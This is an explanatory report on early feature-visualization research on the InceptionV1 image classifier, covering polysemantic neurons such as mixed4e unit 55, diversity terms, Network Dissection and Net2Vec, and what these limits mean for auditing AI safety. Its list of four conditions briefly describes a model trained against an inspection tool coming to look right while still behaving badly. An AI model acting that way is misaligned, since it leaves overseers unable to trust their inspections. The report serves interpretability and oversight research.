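# Polysemantic neurons and misleading visualizations: the limits that early feature visualization reported, and what they meant for AI safety, 2017 to 2019

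## Feature visualization and the hope of checking a model's safety by looking inside

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A computer builds an image step by step to make that part respond as strongly as possible, and a person then looks at the image. Researchers want such techniques because nobody writes the rules a neural network follows. Instead, a training procedure uses examples to adjust millions of numbers until the network answers correctly, and people cannot understand those numbers by reading them.

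Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI made feature visualizations of the inside of an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to photographs. They hoped that understanding networks in this way would help people make AI systems safe. They also reported that some neurons respond to unrelated things, that the images depend on the researcher's choices, and that an image can mislead the viewer.

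Most of this work appeared in three articles in the online journal Distill. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, November 2017) set out the technique. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, March 2018) combined it with other methods and discussed how far to trust the result. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues, March 2019) mapped many neurons acting together rather than single neurons. The first two articles came out of Google, where Chris Olah was on the Google Brain team. By March 2019 Olah and Ludwig Schubert were at OpenAI, and their co-authors Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson were at Google.

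### Neurons, channels and layers

All three articles study one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), after it set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives each class, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan", a probability. Olah and colleagues said they used it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. So the early evidence comes from a network on which the method appeared to work well, and it may work less well on others.

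A neuron is a small calculation that produces one number, called its activation. It multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, gives an example. With inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, so the activation is 0.666. A second neuron with the same inputs but weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero. People often say that a neuron with a high activation "fires".

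A layer is a set of neurons that process the output of earlier layers in parallel. An image network runs the same detectors at every position of the image, so the neurons of a layer form a grid. Each detector has one set of weights and is called a channel. The layer that the articles call mixed4e has 832 channels, each run at 14 by 14 positions, so a single photograph produces 163,072 activations in that layer. If one of the channels detects fur, its 196 activations show roughly where fur appears in the photograph. Fur is then a feature, a property of the input that the network represents.

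Feucht and Bau point out that many researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, while others use it only for a single position. Below, "neuron" means the single number at one position, "channel" means the detector across all positions, and "unit" means either.

InceptionV1 stacks nine large blocks of this kind, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. Google Research (2017), announcing *Feature Visualization*, described a progression through them from edges to textures, then patterns, parts of objects and finally objects. A channel near the input might respond to a vertical line, and one further on to a dog's ear. People labeled these channels by looking at pictures, and much of the later argument is about how good those labels are.

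### How to make a feature visualization

Suppose someone wants to know what unit 11 of layer mixed4a responds to, an example that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used. Write a(x) for the activation of that unit when the image x goes into the network. (For a channel, a(x) combines the activations at all positions.) The goal is the image x that makes a(x) as large as possible, and the search runs as follows:

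1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off a(x).
3. For every pixel and every colour, compute how much a(x) would change if that value rose slightly. This is the derivative, ∂a/∂x.
4. Move every value a little in the direction that raises the activation: x becomes x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image.

If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 would raise the activation by 0.002, the derivative for that value is 0.2, and the pixel gets slightly redder in the next round. A full-size input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, and the computer gets all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation to change the weights while the images stay fixed. For most of the pictures in their article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 rounds with Adam, a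 standard algorithm that adapts the size of each step.

On its own, this search tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit but is meaningless to people. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that prevents this, and their choice of regularizer strongly affects how the image looks.

Feucht and Bau trace feature visualization to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 searched for the input of a fixed overall size that most strongly activated a given unit. In a network trained on handwritten digits, units in early layers responded most to lines and curves in particular places, and units in late layers to whole digits. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied the method at Google to whole classes and, starting from noise, produced recognisable images of bananas. When they did the same for dumbbells, the images showed dumbbells with muscular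 arms attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

An older and simpler way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers call these dataset examples. They are real and varied images, and they can also show what activates the unit weakly or moderately, whereas optimization usually yields one extreme case. But a photograph contains many things at once. If every picture of a dumbbell also has an arm in it, the pictures can't show whether the arm matters to the network. An image optimized from noise is better evidence on this question, because arms appear in it only if arm-like pixels raise the score or the regularizer put them there. The regularizer that Mordvintsev and colleagues describe pushes the image towards the statistics of natural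 images, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated. That constraint seems too crude to draw an arm.

Feature visualization shows what a unit responds to in general. Attribution estimates how much each part of one particular photograph, or each unit in a layer, contributed to the model's answer. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues used a simple version, multiplying a unit's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. If a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3, and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.2 each time that activation rises by 1, the unit gets a credit of 0.6. A saliency map shows such credits as a heat map, usually laid over the photograph.

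Feature visualization and attribution complement each other. Attribution alone might show that unit 538 mattered to a decision, which is of little use without knowing what the unit detects. With a picture of what the unit responds to, a person can read the same result as "the floppy ear detector mattered". In a post of the same title announcing the article on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) called the combination "almost a kind of MRI for neural networks".

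### The safety hope

If people can read what a model computes, they can check it before anyone relies on it. In OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah and Schubert compared neural networks with other critical software. Before deploying an ordinary program, engineers can review the paths through its code and sometimes prove mathematically that it works as it should. They could do far less of this with neural networks, and Olah and Schubert wrote that the lack of understanding "handicaps our ability to audit neural networks" and to ensure their safety where the stakes are high. An auditor who could see inside might also catch a problem that no test had triggered. The year before, Olah and colleagues had ended *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with the prospect of "meaningful human oversight" and of AI systems that are fair, safe and aligned with what people want. How strong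 a claim this supports was under debate by 2019.

### Finding a fault and certifying absence

Checking a model's safety by looking inside it can involve two quite different tasks. One is to show that the model has a particular flaw, and the other is to show that it has no flaw of a given kind.

House inspections illustrate the difference between finding a problem and proving that there is none. The Texas Real Estate Commission's *Online SOPs* require licensed home inspectors to report deteriorated foundation materials, or missing fire separation between a garage and the living space. They do not require inspectors to examine "anything buried, hidden, latent, or concealed" or to "designate conditions as safe". One rotten beam proves that the house has a problem, but a report with no entries is much weaker evidence that the house is sound, since there may be rot behind the plaster.

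When a generated picture of dumbbells showed arms attached to them, it revealed a likely flaw in the network's training data. The picture did not have to be very good, because anyone who doubted it could test the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor. When people use pictures to look for faults, a misleading picture leads them to suspect a flaw that isn't there, and they can generally correct the mistake by testing the network on real images.

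Certification has no such safeguard, because ordinary testing cannot establish that a network is safe. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an exception from Dijkstra himself, which is that a program that accepts only a limited number of inputs can be tested on all of them. InceptionV1 accepts far too many. With 256 brightness levels for each of its 150,528 input values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. A claim that the network never does a certain thing therefore has to rest on something other than trials. Knowledge of how the network works inside is the obvious alternative, since a fact about the mechanism would hold for images that nobody has tried. But the inspection then has to be reliable in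 ways that are not necessary for finding faults.

### Four conditions

The list below gives four conditions an inspection must meet before a clean result can certify safety. The list is this report's own, but it draws on concerns that Olah and colleagues raised in 2018, mostly in the section of their article titled "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?"

1. Stable meaning of units. A unit that stands for fur in one image has to stand for fur in the next, or its label will tell an auditor little about images not yet seen. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are the obvious threat.
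2. Faithful pictures. A feature visualization or a saliency map has to match what the network computes, however convincing it looks.
3. Coverage. The inspection has to account for all the behaviour in which the flaw could sit. Olah and colleagues conceded that their methods showed only specific aspects of a model.
4. Validity when the model was trained to look good. If developers use an inspection tool to decide how to train a model, the model may come to look right in the tool while still behaving badly, a danger that Olah and colleagues described as "the model fooling us".

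Looking at a picture of every channel in a network is feasible, but it covers little of what the network does. The nine blocks of InceptionV1 output 5,488 channels in total, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published a visualization of every one in an appendix. At five seconds each, a person could look at one picture per channel in a working day. They would learn something about what excites each channel most, but very little about what the channels do at ordinary levels of activation or how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

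The articles of 2017 to 2019 address some of the four more than others. Researchers can examine meaning, faithfulness and coverage in an ordinary image classifier, and the cases below do so, sometimes examining several at once. The fourth is harder to study there because Szegedy and colleagues trained InceptionV1 to label photographs, and nobody had rewarded it for looking harmless to an inspector.

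## The 2017 neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars

Unit 55 of layer mixed4e is an early and often repeated example of a neuron without one stable meaning. The layer is the seventh of InceptionV1's nine blocks, far enough from the input for units to respond to parts of objects. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first used the ordinary method of optimizing a single image, which did not reveal that the unit responded to a mixture of things. They then optimized several images at once and pushed them to differ from one another. These images showed cats, foxes and cars, and the article describes the unit as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

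An auditor who saw only the first picture might label the unit "animal face". If the network later labeled a photograph "sports car" and attribution gave unit 55 much of the credit, the auditor might conclude that the network confuses animals with cars, or might search the photograph for a cat. Both mistakes would come from the wrong label.

Repeating the ordinary search from fresh noise doesn't help much. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, note that Erhan and his co-authors tried many random starting images in 2009 and usually ended with the same picture. The search therefore needs something that forces the images to differ.

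### The diversity term

Mordvintsev introduced the idea of adding a diversity term to the search, and Olah refined it. The term is a score that falls when the images in a set resemble one another. To compute it, one needs a measure of resemblance, and comparing pixels would be a poor choice, because a picture of fur shifted slightly to the left has different pixels but shows nothing new. The authors borrowed a better measure from artistic style transfer, a technique that repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting. The procedure goes like this:

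1. Start with several noise images, for example four, and run each through the network.
2. For each image, record how strongly every channel in the layer responds at every position.
3. For each pair of channels i and j, multiply their activations at each position and add up the products: G(i, j) = Σₚ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p), where p runs over the positions. The resulting table is the image's Gram matrix. It records which channels are active, and which are active in the same places.
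4. Write each Gram matrix out as one long list of numbers, g, and compare the lists of every two images by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.
5. Add up the similarities and put a minus sign in front: D = − Σ (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖), where the sum runs over every pair of different images and counts each pair in both orders.
6. Change all the images together so as to raise the target unit's activation on each of them plus λ · D, where λ is a weight that the researcher chooses.

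In mixed4e, with its 832 channels, a Gram matrix has 692,224 entries. An invented layer with two channels, one for fur and one for shiny metal, and only two positions, left and right, is easier to follow. Here are three images:

| Image | Fur (left, right) | Shine (left, right) | Gram matrix as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 |

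In image A's Gram matrix, the first entry is fur with fur, 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and the second is fur with shine, 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Image B is A with left and right swapped. Its Gram matrix is identical because summing over positions discards where things are, so A and B have a similarity of 1, and D = −2. Image C is mostly shine. Its similarity to A is (5 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 28 = 0.43, so for A and C, D = −0.86.

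Suppose the target unit has an activation of 10 on A and on B, and 9.5 on C, and λ is 1. A and B together score 10 + 10 − 2 = 18, while A and C score 10 + 9.5 − 0.86 = 18.64. The pair with one furry and one shiny picture scores higher even though C activates the unit slightly less, which is how cars can turn up next to cats. If λ were 10, A and B would score 20 − 20 = 0, while A and an image that resembles C but does not activate the unit at all would score 10 − 8.6 = 1.4. When λ is too large, the method favors pictures that have nothing to do with the unit.

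"Feature Visualization" acknowledges that the diversity term, which pushes the optimized images to differ, can cause unrelated artifacts such as eyes to appear and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. It also reports little understanding of the benefits of the various forms the term could take. A car in a diverse set is therefore weak evidence by itself that the neuron responds to cars. The article prints dataset photographs that activate the neuron beside the optimized images. These are a useful check, because the diversity term cannot have put a car into a real photograph.

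### Fur, curves and balls

Most of the units that the article uses to demonstrate the method are less strange than unit 55. The ordinary picture for unit 143 of mixed4a, for instance, contains two eyes and edges that only curve downward, so a viewer might infer that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. But some of the diverse pictures have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward. The article concludes that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs broadly support this, and one shows a spoon whose texture and colour are close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

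Eyes in these pictures can mislead in two ways. In the ordinary picture for unit 143 they suggested too narrow a label, and in other pictures the diversity term can add eyes that mean nothing. The spoon is easier to explain. A unit that responds to a texture will respond to anything with that texture, so the label "fur-like texture" fits the spoon quite well.

Unit 9 of mixed5a, one block after mixed4e, responds to several kinds of balls that look quite different. The article calls these different appearances facets, and here they belong to one idea. Unit 97 of mixed4a is a simpler case, with four facets that are all curvy. The article describes a clear separation of soccer balls from golf and tennis balls as the ideal result for unit 9, but the diversity term did not achieve it. The article suggests that methods based on real photographs split facets more naturally, though they may be less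 helpful for predicting how a model will behave on different data.

Diverse pictures improved the label each time, but in different ways. For unit 143, the label became broader but stayed simple. For the balls, the label had to list several appearances, though one word still covered them all. For unit 55, *Feature Visualization* found no word that covers everything, and it called such units "strange mixtures of ideas". The name "poly-semantic" came a year later, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

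### Scuba divers, turtles and trucks

Before 2017, some researchers looking for facets had already found mixtures. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) described a unit whose nine most activating photographs were all of human faces, but which also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another unit responded to flowers, which appeared in none of its top nine photographs but were partly visible in its optimized images.

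In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) studied variation within a class, such as the very different styles of photograph that a network correctly labels "orange" or "pool table". They grouped the activations that training images produced and optimized an image for the centre of each group. They attributed the network's knowledge of this variation to groups of neurons rather than single ones.

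Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune applied a similar idea to single units. They used a close relative of AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier with eight layers. To study the output unit for a class such as "grocery store", they recorded how the network's seventh layer responded to each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class. They plotted the responses on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, and divided the map into ten clusters. Then they averaged the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster and started the usual search from that average instead of from noise.

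The ten starting points produced recognisably different pictures. For "grocery store" they included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. For "movie theater" they included an outside wall at night and seats facing a stage. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, and the variety grew from the third layer on.

Hidden units have no class of their own, so Nguyen and colleagues instead started from the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most. Convolutional layers, which run detectors across the image, behaved much like the output layer. In the sixth and seventh layers, however, many units seemed to be an "amalgam" of very different concepts, and Nguyen and colleagues believed that nobody had reported this before. Pictures for one unit in the sixth layer looked like a scuba diver combined with a turtle.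 Its top 15 photographs also included whales and sharks, so the team suggested that it might be a "something underwater" unit.

That label is appealing, but it did not hold up in the paper's own supplement. Photographs from all the clusters showed that the same unit also responded to bells, human faces and trucks. The paper gives two possible explanations. The clusters might be impure, in which case more clusters or a different search would separate the turtles from the divers. Or the unit might combine several things, or represent an abstract idea that helps to identify many classes.

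They tried to decide between these with deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that trace a unit's activation back to the pixels of a photograph. The deconvolution images were too noisy to be useful. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a bell, human heads and car wheels. Perhaps the unit responded to a rounded outline that vaguely resembles goggles. They wrote that it was unclear "exactly what feature this neuron detects".

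Their method also had a weakness on the units that mattered here. When they started the search for the diver-and-turtle unit from an average image of faces or of cars, it still produced much the same turtle with goggles. For another unit, starting from either a photocopier or a truck led to a yellow dog. If that unit did respond to trucks, only the photographs showed it, and the optimized pictures did not.

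The photographs also need some caution, because how mixed a unit looks depends partly on how far down its list one goes. The validation set that supplied them has only about 50 photographs per class, so around 950 of the top 1,000 for any output unit must show something other than that unit's class. Nguyen and colleagues found leopards and lizards among the photographs that strongly activated the "ostrich" output, which was trained to respond only to ostriches. The trucks in the diver-and-turtle unit's list may be there for the same reason, but this explanation is less convincing for the whales and sharks, which appear in the top 15.

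Nguyen and colleagues showed that a unit can have several facets, and they displayed these convincingly for output units, where the class label determines what belongs together. They clearly distinguished facets from unrelated concepts, but could not establish that difference for the hidden units that had raised the question. They also set the number of clusters by hand and listed finding the true number as an open problem. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, of the research company Conjecture, later credited this supplement and the 2017 article as "perhaps the first" to identify such neurons explicitly in image classifiers. Unit 55 was the more persuasive example because its optimized pictures showed animals and cars separately rather than as one hybrid.

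### Telling a useful union from an unrelated mixture

The grocery store unit responds to both rows of fruit and shop fronts, which look very different, just as the things unit 55 responds to do. People accept the grocery store unit's grouping as sensible because they know what a grocery store is and because the training labels put both kinds of photograph into one class. Hidden units have no such labels, so it is harder to judge whether the things they respond to belong together.

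Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a multifaceted unit as one that responds to several different cases, and a polysemantic unit as a multifaceted one whose cases are unrelated. Their example of a unit that is multifaceted but not polysemantic responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Their example of a polysemantic unit was again unit 55, which they described as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The 2017 description had included foxes but not cat legs, even though Olah and Schubert worked on both articles.

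Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that no "subtle shared feature" explains unit 55, because the pictures contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The legs are the strongest evidence for this. A car's two headlights above a grille resemble a cat's two eyes above a mouth, so the unit could be responding to that arrangement, but a leg has nothing like it. An easy further test would be to paint over the headlights in photographs of cars and see whether the activation falls. The published case for unit 55 rests mainly on looking at pictures, so AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* seems about right in saying that, "as far as anyone can tell", no common feature explains the unit.

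A unit's inputs are of limited help in telling a sensible union of features from a mixture of unrelated ones. In the dog-head case, Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which stay separate over three layers and inhibit each other. Units that respond to both directions appear only after that. A sensible union can therefore have separate sources, just as a mixture can. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits polysemantic neurons into purer features according to the circuits, or groups of connected units, that feed them. The same procedure would presumably also split left-facing from right-facing dog heads, and someone would still have to decide whether the parts belong together.

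How later layers use the unit is probably more informative. If a dog head counts as evidence for "beagle" whichever way it faces, later units can use the combined signal directly. With cats and cars, they have to distinguish the two using other units that respond to only one of them. Olah and colleagues argued that a network can manage this when the two things rarely appear together, which is part of the superposition hypothesis. But the difference is still one of degree. ImageNet has separate classes for soccer balls, golf balls and tennis balls, so later layers also have to separate the output of the ball unit, though few people would call that unit a mixture.

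Some of the difficulty lies with the observer. Someone who had never heard of baseball would struggle to see why a unit responds to a leather glove, a peaked cap and a patch of dirt with white lines, and would wrongly conclude that they were unrelated. The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make, because people are good at inventing themes, and "something underwater" was a reasonable theme for the first 15 photographs.

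A few clear images can show that a unit responds to two unrelated things, but to show that it responds to only one, a researcher has to rule out everything else. Olah and colleagues applied seven kinds of test to units that detect curves, including artificial curves at many angles, an inspection of the weights and a version of the detector with weights they set by hand. They still wrote that these tests don't fully exclude "some rare secondary case" in which the units fire for something else. An auditor who relies on a unit's label needs evidence that the label covers everything the unit responds to, and in 2017 nobody had that evidence for unit 55 or its neighbours.

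### How common such neurons were

Google Research's announcement of the 2017 article "Feature Visualization" said that researchers could visualize what every neuron in the network detects. "Feature Visualization" itself was more careful, concluding from examples like unit 55 that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". It then asked whether combinations of neurons might serve better, a question on which earlier experiments with random directions in activation space had given mixed results.

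The strength of their conclusion depends on how many units are like unit 55. If 1 percent of InceptionV1's 5,488 channels responded to mixtures, an auditor could set aside about 55 channels and trust the labels on the rest. If half did, 2,744 labels would be unreliable, and labeling one unit at a time would be a poor way to inspect the network.

Nobody seems to have published a count of such neurons before 2020. The 2017 article says only that they exist, Nguyen and colleagues wrote of "many" units in two layers, and even *Zoom In* says only that networks "often" contain them. The closest thing to a count comes from Network Dissection, a 2017 method that compares where a unit fires with where people have marked a concept such as grass, sky or dog. For one layer of 384 units, a results page from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory lists 110 units that match one of 40 concepts. A unit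 matches if the overlap of the two areas is at least 4 percent of their combined area, a low threshold. The page gives each unit a single label, so a unit that responded to both dogs and trucks could appear as a dog unit. The other 274 units might be mixtures, or they might respond to a single concept that was not on the list.

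## Experiments comparing single neurons with other directions, 2013 to 2018

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is hard to interpret by itself but may carry a clear signal in combination with other neurons. Between 2013 and 2018, several groups tested whether combinations of neurons are at least as useful to study as single neurons.

### Neurons as axes

If a layer had only two neurons, A and B, each photograph could be plotted as a point on a graph, with A's activation on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The layer's activation space is the set of all possible points, and a direction is an arrow from the origin, written as two numbers whose squares add up to 1. The arrow (1, 0) represents neuron A alone, while (0.6, 0.8) represents a mixture of both neurons. A photograph with A = 3 and B = 4 has an activation of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the second arrow.

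Now suppose that A responds to cats and cars, and B to cats and dogs. The direction (0.71, −0.71) subtracts B from A:

| Photograph | A | B | Activation along (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Dog | 0 | 4 | −2.8 |

Someone who inspected neurons A and B one at a time would find both confusing, even though this invented layer contains a clean car detector in a direction that doesn't lie along either axis. The layer mixed4e has 832 axes instead of two, and infinitely many directions.

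There is still a mechanical reason to expect the neuron axes to be special. A layer's weighted sums treat all directions alike, but the step that replaces negative totals with zero works on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the term "privileged basis" for axes that a network's design favors in this way. Only experiments can show whether training puts readable features on those axes.

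### Random directions, judged by eye and by count

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were among the first to compare single neurons with random directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they picked examples of both from one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each neuron or direction, they found the held-out images that activated it most strongly and looked at whether these had anything in common. They then did the same with AlexNet and photographs.

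The random directions looked just as meaningful as the units. One unit in the digit network seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting it. Two of their captions are relevant to later work because each describes a mixture of strokes. They described one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

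This is fairly weak evidence, however. The paper shows a handful of rows of images, which the researchers judged by eye, without a score or count. The method also uses only the images that activate a direction most, and these may look alike for almost any direction. Images that produce similar activations lie close together in activation space, so those farthest along a given direction have a good chance of being neighbors. Szegedy and colleagues accepted that such an analysis does not explain how a network behaves on the rest of its possible inputs. The other half of their paper is about adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that the network misclassifies them.

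In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units by calculation instead of having people judge them by eye. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labeled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors, most of them pixel by pixel. A unit's score for a concept is the same overlap measure used for the MIT results page, with the areas summed over all the images. The unit counts as firing only where its activation is in the top 0.5 percent of all its activations across the collection.

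Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, people labeled 3,000 pixels "dog", and the two areas overlap on 200. Together they cover 3,800 pixels, so the score is 200 / 3,800 = 0.053. This is above the threshold of 0.04, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80 percent of the area where it fires lies outside dogs. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

Bau and colleagues tested the axes by rotating them. In the two-neuron graph, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces A and B with two mixtures, 0.71 × (A + B) and 0.71 × (A − B). The points don't move, and anyone who knows the angle can recover A and B. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, in a version that recognizes places such as kitchens and coasts. The count fell by 80 percent, though it should have stayed about the same if any direction were as good as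 any other. Smaller rotations lowered it by less.

The rotation did not hurt the network's performance, because the layers above can undo it. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this by retraining the upper layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3 percent to 51.9 percent with the original axes and to 51.7 percent with rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one that classifies places and one that classifies objects, and the count fell in both. So two networks can be equally accurate while one is much harder to read neuron by neuron, and a developer who looks only at accuracy would not notice the difference.

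Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, significantly lowered the number of detectors. Bau, Zhou and their co-authors suspected that the technique lets a network easily rotate its axes as it learns.

The main weakness of the count is that it misses units whose concept is not on the list. People could make sense of 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. For these units, paid raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colors and textures, raters accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones. The 80 percent fall is therefore a fall in matches to listed concepts, and a person might still find a theme in some of the rotated directions that matched none.

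A unit can match a concept and still have more than one meaning. One detector that Zhou, Bau and colleagues displayed, a unit in block 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on places, responds to jets and also to white ellipsoids. They called this a generalization of a concept, but it could equally be a small case of polysemanticity.

### Why the two results seem to conflict

Szegedy and colleagues found no difference between neurons and random directions, while Bau and colleagues found a large one, but the two teams measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the images that most activate a direction share any property, named or not. Bau and colleagues used a harder test, checking whether a direction tracks a named concept across a whole collection of images.

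In the longer study, the best detector for "head" after a random rotation had top images that looked highly consistent, but it scored lower over the whole collection than the best single unit. Anyone who saw only the top images would have rated the two about equally. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) described a related problem in a language model, whose neurons could appear to encode one simple concept when they actually encoded something far more complex.

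To reconcile these results, *Feature Visualization* proposed in 2017 that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. This fits both results. A random rotation in Bau's experiment still left a fifth of the detectors, so a researcher who looked at random directions would keep finding some that made sense. But the article gave no rate. It described its authors' experience, and they had hand-picked the random directions it showed for being interpretable.

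The same article showed that some mixtures are useful. Adding a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic" produced a picture of a black and white mosaic. But the authors already knew what those two units meant. In general, they wrote, "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and they did not know whether particularly meaningful directions exist.

That admission matters more for safety than the comparison with random directions. If random directions are worse than neurons, an auditor should not pick directions at random, but the best directions could still be much better than neurons, as in the car detector example above. A test that samples directions at random is very unlikely to find them.

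### How many channels one concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for directions that represent concepts well instead of using random ones. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network may need to understand a complex scene, so at least some concepts must use several channels.

Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly with AlexNet and the Broden images. For each concept, they trained a set of weights, one per channel in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the channels' thresholded activations would mark the concept's location as accurately as possible. These weights form a direction in activation space. They then compared this direction with the best single channel on held-out images. In a second task, they trained weights only to detect whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

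In marking where a concept appeared, the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6 percent of concepts in the first layer and 75.7 percent in the fifth. In detecting whether a concept was present, it did so for 85 to 90 percent of concepts in every layer. Even for simple concepts such as colors, a combination could score up to four times as high as a single channel.

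The number of channels needed varied widely by concept. In the fifth layer, performance at locating concepts peaked with 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colors. Many channels also served several concepts. About 15 percent of the channels in the first layer were the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in the first task and at least 30 in the second. In most layers, a substantial share of the channels were never the best for any concept.

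Some of this advantage is built in, because a combination can reproduce any single channel by setting the other weights to zero. With enough training images it should therefore never do worse, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the fact that there was one. Of the 133 fifth-layer cases in which the combination was worse at detecting whether a concept was present, 103 had no more than 20 images containing the concept, too few to fit the weights well.

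A concept can also need many channels when each channel has one clear meaning. "Dog" could be the sum of an ear channel, a snout channel and a fur channel. Several concepts can likewise share a channel that has one clear meaning. Channel 66 of the fifth layer was used for sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi interpreted it as a detector for the torso of a farm animal. Their results are consistent both with a network of readable neurons that represent parts of things and with a network full of mixed units like unit 55.

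Their most troubling finding for an auditor is that the best single channel for a concept such as "dog" or "train" often did not fire above its threshold on images that contained the concept. In their printed examples for dogs and airplanes, the single channel gave a sensible outline only on the images where it performed best, while the combination of channels usually gave a recognizable outline even on images where it performed poorly. Someone who looked at the top images for the "dog" channel might conclude that the network detects dogs through that channel, which would be wrong for many images of dogs.

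The trained weights show that a layer contains enough information to find a concept, but the later layers of the network may not combine the channels in the same way, or may not use that information at all. Fong and Vedaldi's method also needs labels for every concept, so it can't discover a direction for an unlabeled one.

Clustering can find directions without labels. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activations of an early layer with 256 neurons into 256 clusters and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each direction by the similarity of its five most activating images, using a measure of visual similarity that they had checked against human judgments. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons. They also scored higher when the comparison used less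 strongly activating images, which partly answers the objection to judging directions only by the images that activate them most. However, clustering already groups similar images, so the comparison somewhat favoured the cluster directions, and the similarity measure matched human judgments well only in early layers.

### Deleting the selective units

Even if some neurons are easy to read, the network may not depend on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at DeepMind by deleting units. They fixed a unit's activation at zero for every image and measured how much worse the network became. They compared this damage with the unit's class selectivity:

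selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1.

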